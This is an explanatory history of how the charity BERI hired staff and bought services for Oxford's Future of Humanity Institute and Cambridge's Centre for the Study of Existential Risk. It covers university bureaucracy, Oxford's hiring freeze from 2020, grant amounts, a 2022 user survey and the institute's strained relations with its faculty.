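# How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported and staffed Oxford's FHI and Cambridge's CSER

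## Why university research centres used an outside charity to hire and buy, 2017 to 2020

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Since the mid-2000s a handful of small university centres have studied them, including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that hires people, buys things and pays contractors for such centres, free of charge. It began in 2017 and within about three years had worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge.

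All three universities have their own personnel, purchasing and finance staff. How universities handle donations helps explain why their researchers went elsewhere for a web developer or a research assistant.

### The three organisations

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, but it ran until April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history written at its closure by one of those three researchers. Up to 2016, the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school within the university, supplied 60% of FHI's funds, while the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied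 20% each. Larger grants followed from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI's entire income was around £1 million a year when Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the first of those grants.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. They announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its founding executive director, and Sandberg describes the two centres as siblings. CSER works on biological and environmental risks, artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. In February 2020, CSER reported in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* that it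 had hired four people and was recruiting four more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set up BERI in February 2017. For the first months, its staff were Critch as unpaid executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, for $50,000. The fund's manager sent everything then available, $14,838, and other donors made up the difference. The manager reasoned in the fund's *March 2017* (2017) that a body independent of any university could help several groups at once and move faster than a university.

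Larger donors followed, and by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's total includes a gift of about $5 million in December 2017, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records. That gift funded BERI's separate programme of cash grants to other organisations, not hiring and buying.

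### How a centre can have money and be unable to spend it

A research centre inside a university is usually not a separate legal entity, so it cannot sign an employment contract or hold a bank account. A donor who wants to fund the centre normally pays the university, and the university's rules then govern the money. A new post typically needs a job description, a grade on the pay scale, an advertisement and an appointment panel. A purchase may have to go through an approved supplier, and a contract through the contracts office.

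Each of these requirements makes sense for an institution that employs thousands of people and has to treat applicants fairly. Together they set a minimum amount of work for every transaction, however small. A centre hiring a graphic designer for a week can face much of the same paperwork as a department hiring a lecturer for five years.

FHI's administrators jokingly measured bureaucratic work in a unit called the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how many emails it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account within the Philosophy Faculty so that FHI could start using the money. The funder and the University had both already approved the grant.

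This is a single case, probably memorable because it was so bad. Sandberg doesn't give the size of the grant or the time it took, and he warns at the start that the history is not unbiased. Still, if a small grant took even a tenth of that effort, a sensible administrator would wonder which small grants were worth accepting.

FHI also struggled to spend large grants. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent even though there were people who wanted to join FHI. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and, later, its hiring freeze from 2020.

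The rules also affected whom FHI could hire and for how long. Sandberg writes that senior appointments were nearly impossible if the candidate's home discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. Dismissing anyone was also impossible in practice, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This was a workable way to try out philosophers, but it was very slow for testing whether someone could do practical work such as building a website.

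Oxford's slow administration was not unusual. Contracts staff at the University of Manchester wrote in the university's *Researchers supported by "an invisible framework"* (2025) that agreeing terms for a research project had once been fairly simple, but had become much more complex and time-consuming over the previous decade. They attributed this to more collaboration across borders, stricter regulation and large funders who insist on their own terms.

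Sometimes a centre needed outside help simply because university staff were unavailable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, held its first workshop in 2017, at short notice and outside office hours. No university employee was free to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. CHAI also needed help with its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had built and was maintaining in time she could have spent on research.

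Faster paperwork would not solve another problem, which is that young researchers advance by publishing. Cleaning up a software package so that others can use it, or reproducing an old result in usable form, does little for their careers. Research groups therefore needed some work done that none of their members had much reason to do. BERI pointed out in its 2017 funding proposal that the same work can look good on the record of a contractor who wants a job in industry.

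### How BERI hires and buys

BERI solved this by keeping the money for such jobs out of the university. Donors give to BERI, either for its general running or for its work with a particular group. A researcher in that group then requests a hire or purchase. In 2017 the executive director vetted each request, considering how much good it would do and whether the help would be hard to get elsewhere. If BERI agrees, it hires the employee or contractor, or makes the purchase, in its own name. The research group then directs the work.

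According to Milli, once BERI had put a professional web developer on CHAI's site, anyone at CHAI could email the developer a request and usually had the change the same day. BERI paid for the developer, but requests did not go through BERI. This pattern continued as BERI grew. Sawyer Bernath, who had by then taken over from Critch, wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022) that every hire of the previous three years was embedded in a research group and had no part in running BERI itself.

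Bernath's list of typical jobs in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) includes hiring a research assistant for one month at two days' notice. Suppose a Cambridge researcher has a report due in five weeks and knows a suitable graduate. The researcher writes to BERI on Monday, and by Wednesday BERI has signed a one-month contract with the graduate, as the employer or, if the graduate works freelance, as the client. BERI pays the graduate from donated money, and the university receives no bill. The researcher supervises the graduate, choosing the reading and checking the notes.

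The ordinary route is to hire through the university, as CSER did when it advertised for a research assistant in 2025. The advert, *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, offered 22.2 hours a week for twelve months in the first instance. It set a closing date for applications and a start in mid-August or as soon as possible afterwards. This process works well for a job that lasts a year, but it would have been too slow for the report due in five weeks.

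BERI could hire quickly partly because a hiring mistake did it little harm. Its policy in 2017 was to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them anything larger, and its budget allowed for several such trials per role. Hiring an assistant for one month costs less than one of these trials. If FHI hired the wrong person, it had to wait two or three years for the contract to end.

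BERI has the legal duties of an employer but hardly sees the assistant's daily work, which the researcher manages. Normally the same organisation would both employ and manage the assistant. The split hardly matters for a month of literature searches, but it matters more in longer jobs, and the assistant never holds a university post however long the job lasts.

Much of the list is more mundane than hiring. Bernath mentions monthly software subscriptions, payments to contractors abroad and goods from suppliers that a university does not support. In a later call for applicants, BERI added equipment, food and an Uber account for travel. It could also handle large purchases. Some time after November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to BERI for its work with CHAI. BERI was to use the money to buy computing resources, help set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use and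 hire a part-time system administrator to help manage it. One would expect a university to provide the cluster and the administrator, but the donor chose to fund them through a charity.

*BERI is Hiring* includes an account by a deputy director who logged 35% of a year's hours on direct support of the university groups: check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchases. The other 65% went to accounts, management and other work. BERI still has to do the paperwork the universities would otherwise handle, but it is a small organisation with fewer rules and with people whose main job is to get it done.

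### The 2017 proposal and the first Open Philanthropy grants

When BERI applied to Open Philanthropy in 2017, it had roughly $50,000, including pledges and a $5,000 loan. It asked for $403,890 to cover 18 months. Of this, $162,490 would pay for core operations, including a part-time deputy director, since Critch wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI. The other $241,400 would pay for contractors to work with CHAI, with a machine learning engineer first on the list and an illustrator last. A possible additional $245,810 would let BERI expand and offer the same contractors more work, some of it with other researchers. The case for a large sum up front was that good contractors want some assurance of a year's work, which BERI could not give.

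The proposal named FHI and CHAI as groups BERI expected to support over the following year. The evidence that it would support FHI was fairly thin. FHI had expressed interest, and a few small projects were in development. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, wrote only that he hoped Oxford "might benefit" once BERI had more capacity. The proposal did not mention CSER. BERI was then working only on AI safety, the field its leaders knew, whereas CSER's interests were much broader.

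BERI also promised to keep records of the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied the researchers were. It would share these with funders in confidence but not publish them on its website. This is understandable for a charity that deals with individual researchers' complaints about their universities, but it leaves outsiders with much less information.

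Open Philanthropy recommended the full $403,890 in July 2017, without the extra sum for expansion. It explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support, and that BERI was valuable insofar as it could provide CHAI with that support. It called help for other universities "plausible". Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, had earlier worked at FHI as an AI safety researcher and so knew something of Oxford's administration.

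These organisations had close links. Kyle Scott, one of FHI's main operations staff, left Oxford for BERI in the third quarter of 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). By December BERI was helping FHI host a lunch at a machine learning conference in California. BERI's donors and first users largely knew one another, which probably made it easier to trust a new charity to hire for others. It also means the early enthusiasm for BERI came from a small circle.

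In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support for BERI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* states that the grant was meant to help BERI establish new collaborations. In May 2020 BERI opened applications for its free services to a wider set of university groups and individual researchers, citing the pandemic as another reason to try new ways of getting things done.

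In the same announcement, BERI said it had provided over $1 million of administrative and operational support since 2017 to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, but it did not say how much went to each university. Berkeley may well have received the most, since CHAI was BERI's first partner and the main focus of the 2017 grant. The total was modest, as $1 million over three years is less than FHI alone was spending each year in 2017. BERI could supply the English centres with contractors, events and equipment on that budget, but it could not have covered their payrolls.

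## What BERI did for FHI and CSER, before and during Oxford's hiring freeze

In BERI's first years, FHI could still hire through Oxford, though slowly, and BERI provided extras such as the conference lunch of December 2017. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. An outside charity then became one of the few ways FHI could take on anyone new. A grant round in the first half of 2021 included recommendations of $495,000 for BERI's work with FHI and $37,000 for its work with CSER. No freeze was reported at CSER's university, Cambridge.

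### When the freeze began and whom it stopped

Sandberg writes that the faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history that draws on interviews with former staff, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020. The freeze covered new research scholars as well as new staff, though FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception.

One former employee remembered receiving a job offer in late 2020, starting in October 2021 and being among the last to join. The Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two-year posts, tried and failed to recruit a new cohort in January 2021. These dates are consistent if the faculty stopped new recruitment around the end of 2020 but let FHI honour offers it had already made. The October hire may instead have been one of the negotiated exceptions. Either would explain why some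 people remember the freeze as starting in 2021.

The pandemic, which led many universities to pause hiring, doesn't account for FHI's hiring freeze. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group in the same faculty, kept recruiting long after FHI had stopped. Former staff and the faculty disagree about who was to blame for the difference.

FHI's two- and three-year contracts made the freeze worse. The freeze lasted more than three years, so any such contract in force when it began would expire before it ended unless the faculty agreed to extend it. The Research Scholars Programme was especially vulnerable because, without new scholars, it would have none left after about two years. Its leader, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned in August 2021.

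According to Ough, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI, left that month after five years. She had sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

### The money Oxford held

FHI was not short of money when the freeze began, because much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant of 2018 was still unspent. Open Philanthropy had intended the largest parts for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity researchers and FHI's Governance of AI team, all of which required hiring or keeping people. It had committed $12,250,810 and made the remainder, roughly $5 million at 2018 exchange rates, conditional on successful hiring.

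Because of the freeze, FHI couldn't spend the grant money already at Oxford on new salaries or meet the condition for receiving the rest.

BERI could not free the money at Oxford, which the university administered. Oxford could in principle have used the grant to buy services from an outside supplier, but that contract would have gone through the same administration that was already struggling with FHI's hires. A donor who wanted FHI to have another research assistant in 2021 had to find new money for BERI while the old money stayed at Oxford. Open Philanthropy still held the uncommitted part, however, and could have agreed to spend it elsewhere.

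Open Philanthropy nevertheless kept funding FHI through the University of Oxford, recommending $3,121,861 over two years for the institute's early-career programmes some time after May 2020. This is probably the large grant for the Research Scholars Programme that the former employee dates to April 2021. The programme still took on no new scholars, because the faculty would not fill university posts even when there was money for them.

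### The 2021 grants to BERI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors. In the first half of 2021, six advisers assessed applications for Tallinn and the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The advisers estimated how much good each further sum would do at each organisation, and the donors decided how far to rely on each adviser. The results are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). These are the entries for FHI, CSER and their collaborators:

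| Purpose | Charity receiving the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BERI's collaboration with FHI | BERI | $495,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, at FHI | BERI | $17,000 |
| Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI | BERI | $253,000 |
| CSER | Cambridge in America | $145,000 |
| BERI's collaboration with CSER | BERI | $37,000 |

BERI uses "collaboration" to mean a standing agreement to support one research group. The $495,000 consists of recommended grants of $478,000 from Tallinn and $17,000 from McCaleb. The fund warned that some grants might fall through if the donors found them difficult to complete.

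The fund lists the purpose of both FHI grants only as general support, without job titles, projects or numbers of people. BERI and FHI could therefore spend the money on whatever FHI's researchers needed. They probably spent it on contractors, assistants, software and events, which BERI normally pays for.

All the money for FHI in this round went through BERI, while most of the money for CSER went through Cambridge in America, a charity that collects American donations for the university. Tallinn's $1 million for David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, also went through this charity. Tallinn was evidently willing to give a university large sums for a particular group. Oxford's fundraising freeze is the obvious explanation for why FHI got no direct gift, although the fund doesn't give a reason.

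$495,000 was a lot of money for BERI, which spent about $2.3 million on all its university groups in 2021, but it was less than 3% of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI at the exchange rate of the time. If a research assistant cost BERI $60,000 a year including taxes and overheads, the money would have paid for eight assistants for a year. They would have helped an institute that was losing staff, but they couldn't have replaced the senior researchers who left.

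The size of the grant is also only weak evidence that the advisers agreed about its value, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour organisations that at least one adviser was excited about over those that everyone moderately liked. The round also may not include everything that donors gave BERI for FHI. According to BERI's *Transparency*, the charity publishes donors' names only if they agree.

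### What a BERI employee could do at FHI

Oxford's hiring freeze didn't apply to people BERI employed, because they weren't Oxford hires. This follows from how BERI worked everywhere, and the 2021 grants make it likely that FHI got staff through BERI to some extent.

The $253,000 listed for Trager and Barnhart, both political scientists, was for their work on AI governance with FHI's governance team. As established academics, they could work with colleagues at Oxford without holding posts there. BERI received the money, so Oxford did not have to accept it.

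This substitute was much worse for a junior researcher hoping to become a research scholar. The programme offered two years at a well-known Oxford institute and an Oxford post to put on a CV. BERI could pay someone to do similar work, perhaps under the same supervisor, but it couldn't give them a university affiliation. Ough reports that when FHI's own staff discussed taking the whole institute out of the university, they were reluctant because they valued the Oxford connection.

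The difference in employer also mattered if something went wrong between a BERI assistant and an Oxford researcher who worked together, because each would answer to their own employer. BERI has its own code of conduct for employees and contractors, and says that anyone with a complaint about their behaviour can write to its executive director or contact an outside mediator.

BERI also couldn't exempt FHI's existing staff from the university's rules. In 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House, an office building it shared with several non-profits. Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million to Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, to support this shared office space. University regulations still applied to FHI's staff there and barred them from using the building's nap room.

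Sandberg writes that FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, but doesn't explain why. BERI could presumably have found FHI a web developer within days, as it had found one for CHAI. That would have solved the problem if FHI only lacked someone with the skills and time, but if the university controlled access to the site, a developer on BERI's payroll couldn't have updated it either.

The same applies to the administrative work that wore Singh out. A BERI assistant could have booked travel or organised a workshop, but only someone with standing in Oxford's own system could get a contract or grant through the university, and FHI had too few such people.

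### The COVID-19 forecasts

One of FHI's pandemic projects came close to the kind of work BERI existed to do. Early in 2020, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. It supplied analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting during the first wave, wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned governments about a second wave.

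A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion didn't happen. Ough writes that accepting the money was too difficult for the university, partly because the project would have spent it on outside software engineers.

The trouble seems to have begun before the hiring freeze. Ough dates the freeze to late 2020, and Kulveit was trying to prepare for a second wave soon after the first. The fundraising freeze may have started earlier that year, but Ough attributes the failure to paperwork and doesn't mention a ban. So FHI could lose a project to Oxford's ordinary procedures even when it was still allowed to hire.

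In principle, BERI could have removed both obstacles. The money had not yet reached Oxford, so the donor could have sent it to BERI instead. The engineers didn't need university posts, so BERI could have signed their contracts and Kulveit could have directed their work. In May 2020 BERI was also inviting more university researchers to apply for its services.

Whether anyone asked BERI is unknown. Ough's account of the project doesn't mention the charity, so it isn't evidence that BERI refused, or that it tried and failed. A request might have failed for several reasons. BERI exists to reduce existential risks, and its leaders might have thought that forecasting a second wave of COVID-19 was too far from that purpose. The funder might have wanted the university to be responsible for the work. Governments might have been less willing to rely on the forecasts if Oxford's role in them became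 unclear. Engineers who arrived three months late would have been of little use, even if three months was fast by Oxford's standards.

The failure is good evidence that FHI needed an outside employer for some of its work, but it is not evidence that BERI, as it was in 2020, could have done this job.

### Other ways around Oxford's administration

Another charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, registered in England and Wales on 23 November 2020, according to Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation*. It existed partly to support FHI and could also fund other educational projects. Setting up a charity usually takes months, so its founders had probably begun before the hiring freeze, perhaps because of the older difficulties with grants and contracts.

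As a separate charitable company, the Foundation could, like BERI, raise money and employ people without going through the faculty. It had the advantage of being British, but it was new, while BERI already had staff who handled hiring and purchases for other groups. The Foundation seems to have had little presence in FHI's daily life. The former employee who arrived in October 2021 worked in FHI's offices until January 2023 and never heard anything about it. That is only one person's experience, and most researchers may not notice a charity that pays bills in the background. But a researcher who needed an assistant would have had to know about the Foundation to ask it for one.

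Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses through the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that received the money for the office. BERI was therefore not the only outside body paying for things that a university department would normally provide.

FHI's Governance of AI team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had started the team in 2017, and it had grown into the largest at FHI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Dafoe's move to the AI company DeepMind was another reason.

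In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still listed the team as part of FHI and recommended $17,000 for it through BERI. Later that year, the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) included $591,000 for the now-independent centre, through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two rounds considered different applications, so the increase was not simply a reward for leaving. But once it had left, the team could seek a large budget of its own and fill long-term posts without asking the Faculty of Philosophy.

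BERI could not have given the team that freedom while the team remained part of FHI. It could add the occasional contractor or research assistant, but the team's core staff would still have needed university contracts. Becoming independent solved that problem, but the team lost its Oxford affiliation. It also left FHI without its largest team when FHI was already unable to replace departing staff.

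### CSER

CSER used BERI under much easier conditions. By the end of 2021 it was one of BERI's five main collaborations, along with FHI, CHAI and groups at Stanford and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. BERI had about ten more groups on trial. Even so, the $37,000 recommended for CSER's collaboration was less than a tenth of the sum for FHI's.

That amount might pay for a part-time assistant for a year, or for several one-month contracts and some software. As with the FHI grants, the fund lists it only as general support. BERI could also have paid for CSER's requests from its unrestricted donations, so CSER may have received more than $37,000 in help. Still, the smaller sum fits a centre that could get most of what it needed through its own university.

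CSER continued to add people during Oxford's freeze. In the first three months of 2022, it welcomed a personal assistant and administrator for its sustainable finance team and three visitors who worked on risk communication, complex systems and volcanoes (CSER, 2022). It also had a new academic programme manager, Paul Ingram, who had long experience in disarmament. Either Cambridge or an outside charity could have employed the assistant.

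The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, gave CSER the money to fund its director's post for five years. Matthew Connelly, a historian, became director in July 2023. According to the institute's summary of the grant, CSER could not have recruited a director of this calibre without the donation. A few months after Connelly started, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

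## How well the arrangement worked, according to users, donors and accounts written after FHI closed

The only measure of BERI's effect on the groups it supported is a survey it ran in January 2022, a little over a year into Oxford's hiring freeze. BERI asked 58 people what difference its help had made, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. BERI had helped 47 of the 58 in 2021 and had worked closely with the rest before then.

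### What BERI's users said

Each respondent estimated what share of their own BERI-supported projects fitted a description. These are the averages:

| Description of the project | Average share |
|---|---|
| Would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% |
| Would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% |
| BERI's involvement made it slower or more difficult | 1% |

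The 1% comes from one person's answer. Of the 23 people who answered the question, 22 said BERI had got in the way of none of their projects, and one said 20%. The average was 0.9%, which BERI rounded to 1%.

The averages also count every respondent equally, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had a single project and says it depended entirely on BERI, while another had 20 projects and says two did. The average of 100% and 10% is 55%, but only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, depended on BERI. BERI acknowledges that its results falsely assume each collaborator had the same number of projects. So the 35% reflects a typical respondent's experience, and the true share of projects could be well above or below it.

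Thirty people did not reply. If all of them had said that none of their projects depended on BERI, the 35% would have fallen to 17%. That assumption is pessimistic, because busy people ignore surveys even about services they like, and 17% would still be respectable for a charity that mostly handles contracts and purchases. A more serious worry is that BERI asked people to rate a free service they hoped to keep using. Anonymity helps with this, but respondents could still be wrong about what would have happened without BERI.

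BERI gave no separate results for FHI or CSER. The survey averaged two replies per collaboration, so separate results might have identified the respondents. FHI's respondents probably tended to say that their projects would not have happened without BERI, since Oxford had closed the normal route to hiring. CSER could usually hire through Cambridge, so BERI is more likely to have saved it time. These are guesses based on the two centres' circumstances, and they can't be checked against the survey.

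The written comments are mostly about speed and ease. One respondent described "help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. Five of the ten favourable comments praised the respondent's own contact at BERI, which suggests the service depended heavily on a few capable people.

Respondents made only two real complaints. One found BERI's advice about 90% good and wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition instead. Another lost BERI's support after leaving an eligible organisation, had to move their operations elsewhere, and would have liked BERI to help for longer. This second problem mattered for FHI because people were leaving throughout the freeze. BERI supported researchers as members of a group, so someone who left to start a new project could lose their administrative help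 just when they had no institution to support them.

### What donors thought

An individual donor who published a long annual review of AI safety organisations judged BERI "very promising" in December 2020. The donor thought university groups gave the field a valuable connection to mainstream academia but were inefficient because they depended on the central university and had limited control over their own academics. Giving through BERI could strengthen these groups while keeping the money focused on existential risk, which a direct grant might not do.

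The reviewer's one concern was that BERI was close to a one-man operation. The reviewer knew Critch well but very little about Bernath, who had taken over. BERI had spent $3.12 million in 2020 and planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2021. It had about $2.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly a year. Researchers who relied on BERI assistants therefore depended on its small staff and on further donations.

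The reviewer expected to donate to BERI but saw less reason to give to FHI, which seemed unlikely to benefit much from extra money. That was a fair judgment, since FHI had a large unspent grant. However, the reviewer assessed BERI's strategy and finances, not the results of any particular hire.

A CSER employee replied that BERI was a great organisation and a good choice for donors, but added that CSER, FHI and CHAI also accepted gifts directly, and gave links for donating to CSER and FHI. The praise is some evidence that the arrangement worked, since CSER used BERI. It is also understandable that the employee mentioned direct gifts, because a gift to the university can pay for a permanent researcher, while a gift to BERI pays for help.

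By the end of 2021, the same reviewer understood that Oxford had banned FHI from fundraising. FHI was very hard to assess because it would not share its finances, but it apparently had enough money to last until the new year, when fundraising was expected to resume. If FHI and its donors thought the freeze was nearly over, short-term help through BERI made sense. It looks less adequate in hindsight, because the freeze lasted until FHI closed.

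In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of BERI's first donors, recommended $250,000 for BERI, one of the fund's largest grants that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended funding BERI, so donors who followed the field closely still thought it worth supporting after four years.

### BERI's absence from the histories of FHI

Neither Ough nor Sandberg mentions BERI, although Sandberg's report is thorough enough to cover FHI's changing logos. He lists FHI's funding in some detail, including £225,000 from a private donor and $1.8 million that its researchers received from the Future of Life Institute's first grant round, but he leaves out the 2021 grant for BERI's work with FHI.

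There are innocent explanations for this. Money given to BERI never entered FHI's accounts, so it wouldn't appear in a list of FHI's income. BERI was reportedly relaxed about credit, and some of the work it supported did not acknowledge it. Sandberg was a researcher, not an administrator, and he quotes Bostrom's remark that even FHI's researchers probably didn't fully appreciate what went on behind the scenes. Ough was writing about FHI's ideas and its quarrel with Oxford, so he had little reason to ask who paid for software.

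BERI may therefore have helped FHI a good deal without either author noticing. But if it had kept FHI going after 2020, someone describing the final years would surely have said so. Sandberg instead describes the loss of lead researchers and of most of a promising group of junior ones. He ends by advising anyone who wants to start another FHI to use short renewable contracts, tolerate eccentrics and shield the institute as much as possible from university bureaucracy, but he does not suggest hiring through an outside charity.

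### Why FHI and the faculty fell out

Every former FHI employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty of Philosophy had designed the freezes and other restrictions to stifle their work. Bostrom described a stream of new rules and procedures, and wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. Several staff said relations got worse after Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair in 2018. Staff also suspected the faculty of sabotaging a plan to move FHI to the physics department. Timpson did not comment, so these criticisms of the faculty come almost entirely from the people it restricted.

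Some of those people also blamed FHI. Sandberg complains of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. His admission deserves more weight than his complaint because he had good reason to leave it out.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the FHI administrator who went on to run CSER, was harsher. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought FHI's handling of the faculty was probably the biggest cause of its closure, though he also thought Oxford had behaved very badly at times. He had left years before the freeze, so he could describe how the relationship first deteriorated but not what finally made the faculty act.

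Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 was written closer to the events. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom believed it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The freeze had begun before the letter was written, but the letter may have prolonged it.

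The faculty's known grievances were small. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. A lapse like that wouldn't explain a hiring freeze by itself. But FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and a small office that repeatedly has to fix a much bigger group's mistakes may well stop wanting that group to grow.

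Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. FHI staff said Oxford did not take this well.

In its statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and, having done so, decided to close FHI. Bostrom reports that the university privately told him the reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. When FHI closed, the faculty had not made public its reasons for the earlier freeze, according to an article kept by the Longterm Wiki.

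A scandal in January 2023 made things worse. Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist. He says the university also told him that the email played no part in the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the scandal, so the scandal can't explain it. But FHI lost months in which it might have negotiated, because the suspension barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues and the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them, as that was a matter for the director.

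### The institute that kept hiring

The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty as FHI, provides a rough test of these explanations. It opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and its subjects included existential risk, the long-term future and artificial intelligence. In late 2020, as FHI's hiring stopped, the institute had just hired four postdoctoral researchers, two in economics and two in philosophy. It planned to raise its spending from £850,000 a year to about £1.4 million.

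It later found a director from outside Oxford as well, the economist Eva Vivalt. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she described taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, Hilary Greaves. Appointing a director on leave from another university may have been easier than making the senior appointments outside philosophy that FHI had struggled to make, but Oxford evidently could bring in a senior economist for such an institute.

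The faculty was therefore not opposed to all research on humanity's distant future, and it could still process new hires, so something about FHI in particular must have mattered. We can't tell from the comparison whether the faculty disliked FHI or FHI was unusually hard to work with, because the other institute would have been free to recruit in either case.

It is also consistent with Oxford's explanation about capacity. An office that could manage four new postdocs might still have struggled with FHI, which had been a large institute with a great deal of money to spend. The Global Priorities Institute was also easier for philosophers to appreciate. Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible". Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, which in Bowerman's terms was the kind of work the faculty valued.

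Ough also notes that the Global Priorities Institute had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but it has since closed, at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. Its own history gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the faculty was responsible. The institute could also have closed because its funding ended or its leaders moved on.

The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew the faculty's administration and neglected its administrators, and that the faculty responded by stopping FHI's growth instead of finding a way to support it. This fits Sandberg's admissions, Oxford's private explanation and the different treatment of the smaller institute. The faculty need not have set out to destroy FHI, although some of its members may have been glad to see it close.

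### Whether outside hiring helped or harmed relations with Oxford

If Oxford really lacked the capacity to manage FHI, each person BERI hired should have helped a little, because the faculty had one fewer appointment to process. But the faculty could also have resented the practice, because a freeze is meant to stop a group from growing, and an administrator who met new assistants on an outside payroll might reasonably have felt that FHI was evading it. The complaints about email and risk assessments suggest that the faculty was concerned that people were doing FHI's work outside university rules.

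No published account records which of these happened, or whether the faculty knew about BERI. Ough does not list outside hires among the grievances. This is weak evidence that they were not a major cause of trouble, because the faculty never gave its own account.

Outside help may also have made it seem less urgent for FHI to repair its relationship with the faculty, since a charity could get things done without the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that FHI should have repaired that relationship instead of praising its administrators for working the absurdly long hours it made necessary. But BERI was small when FHI first dealt with it, and the relationship was already poor before BERI existed. CSER also used BERI for years without any reported freeze at Cambridge, so hiring through a charity does not necessarily turn a university against its research centre.
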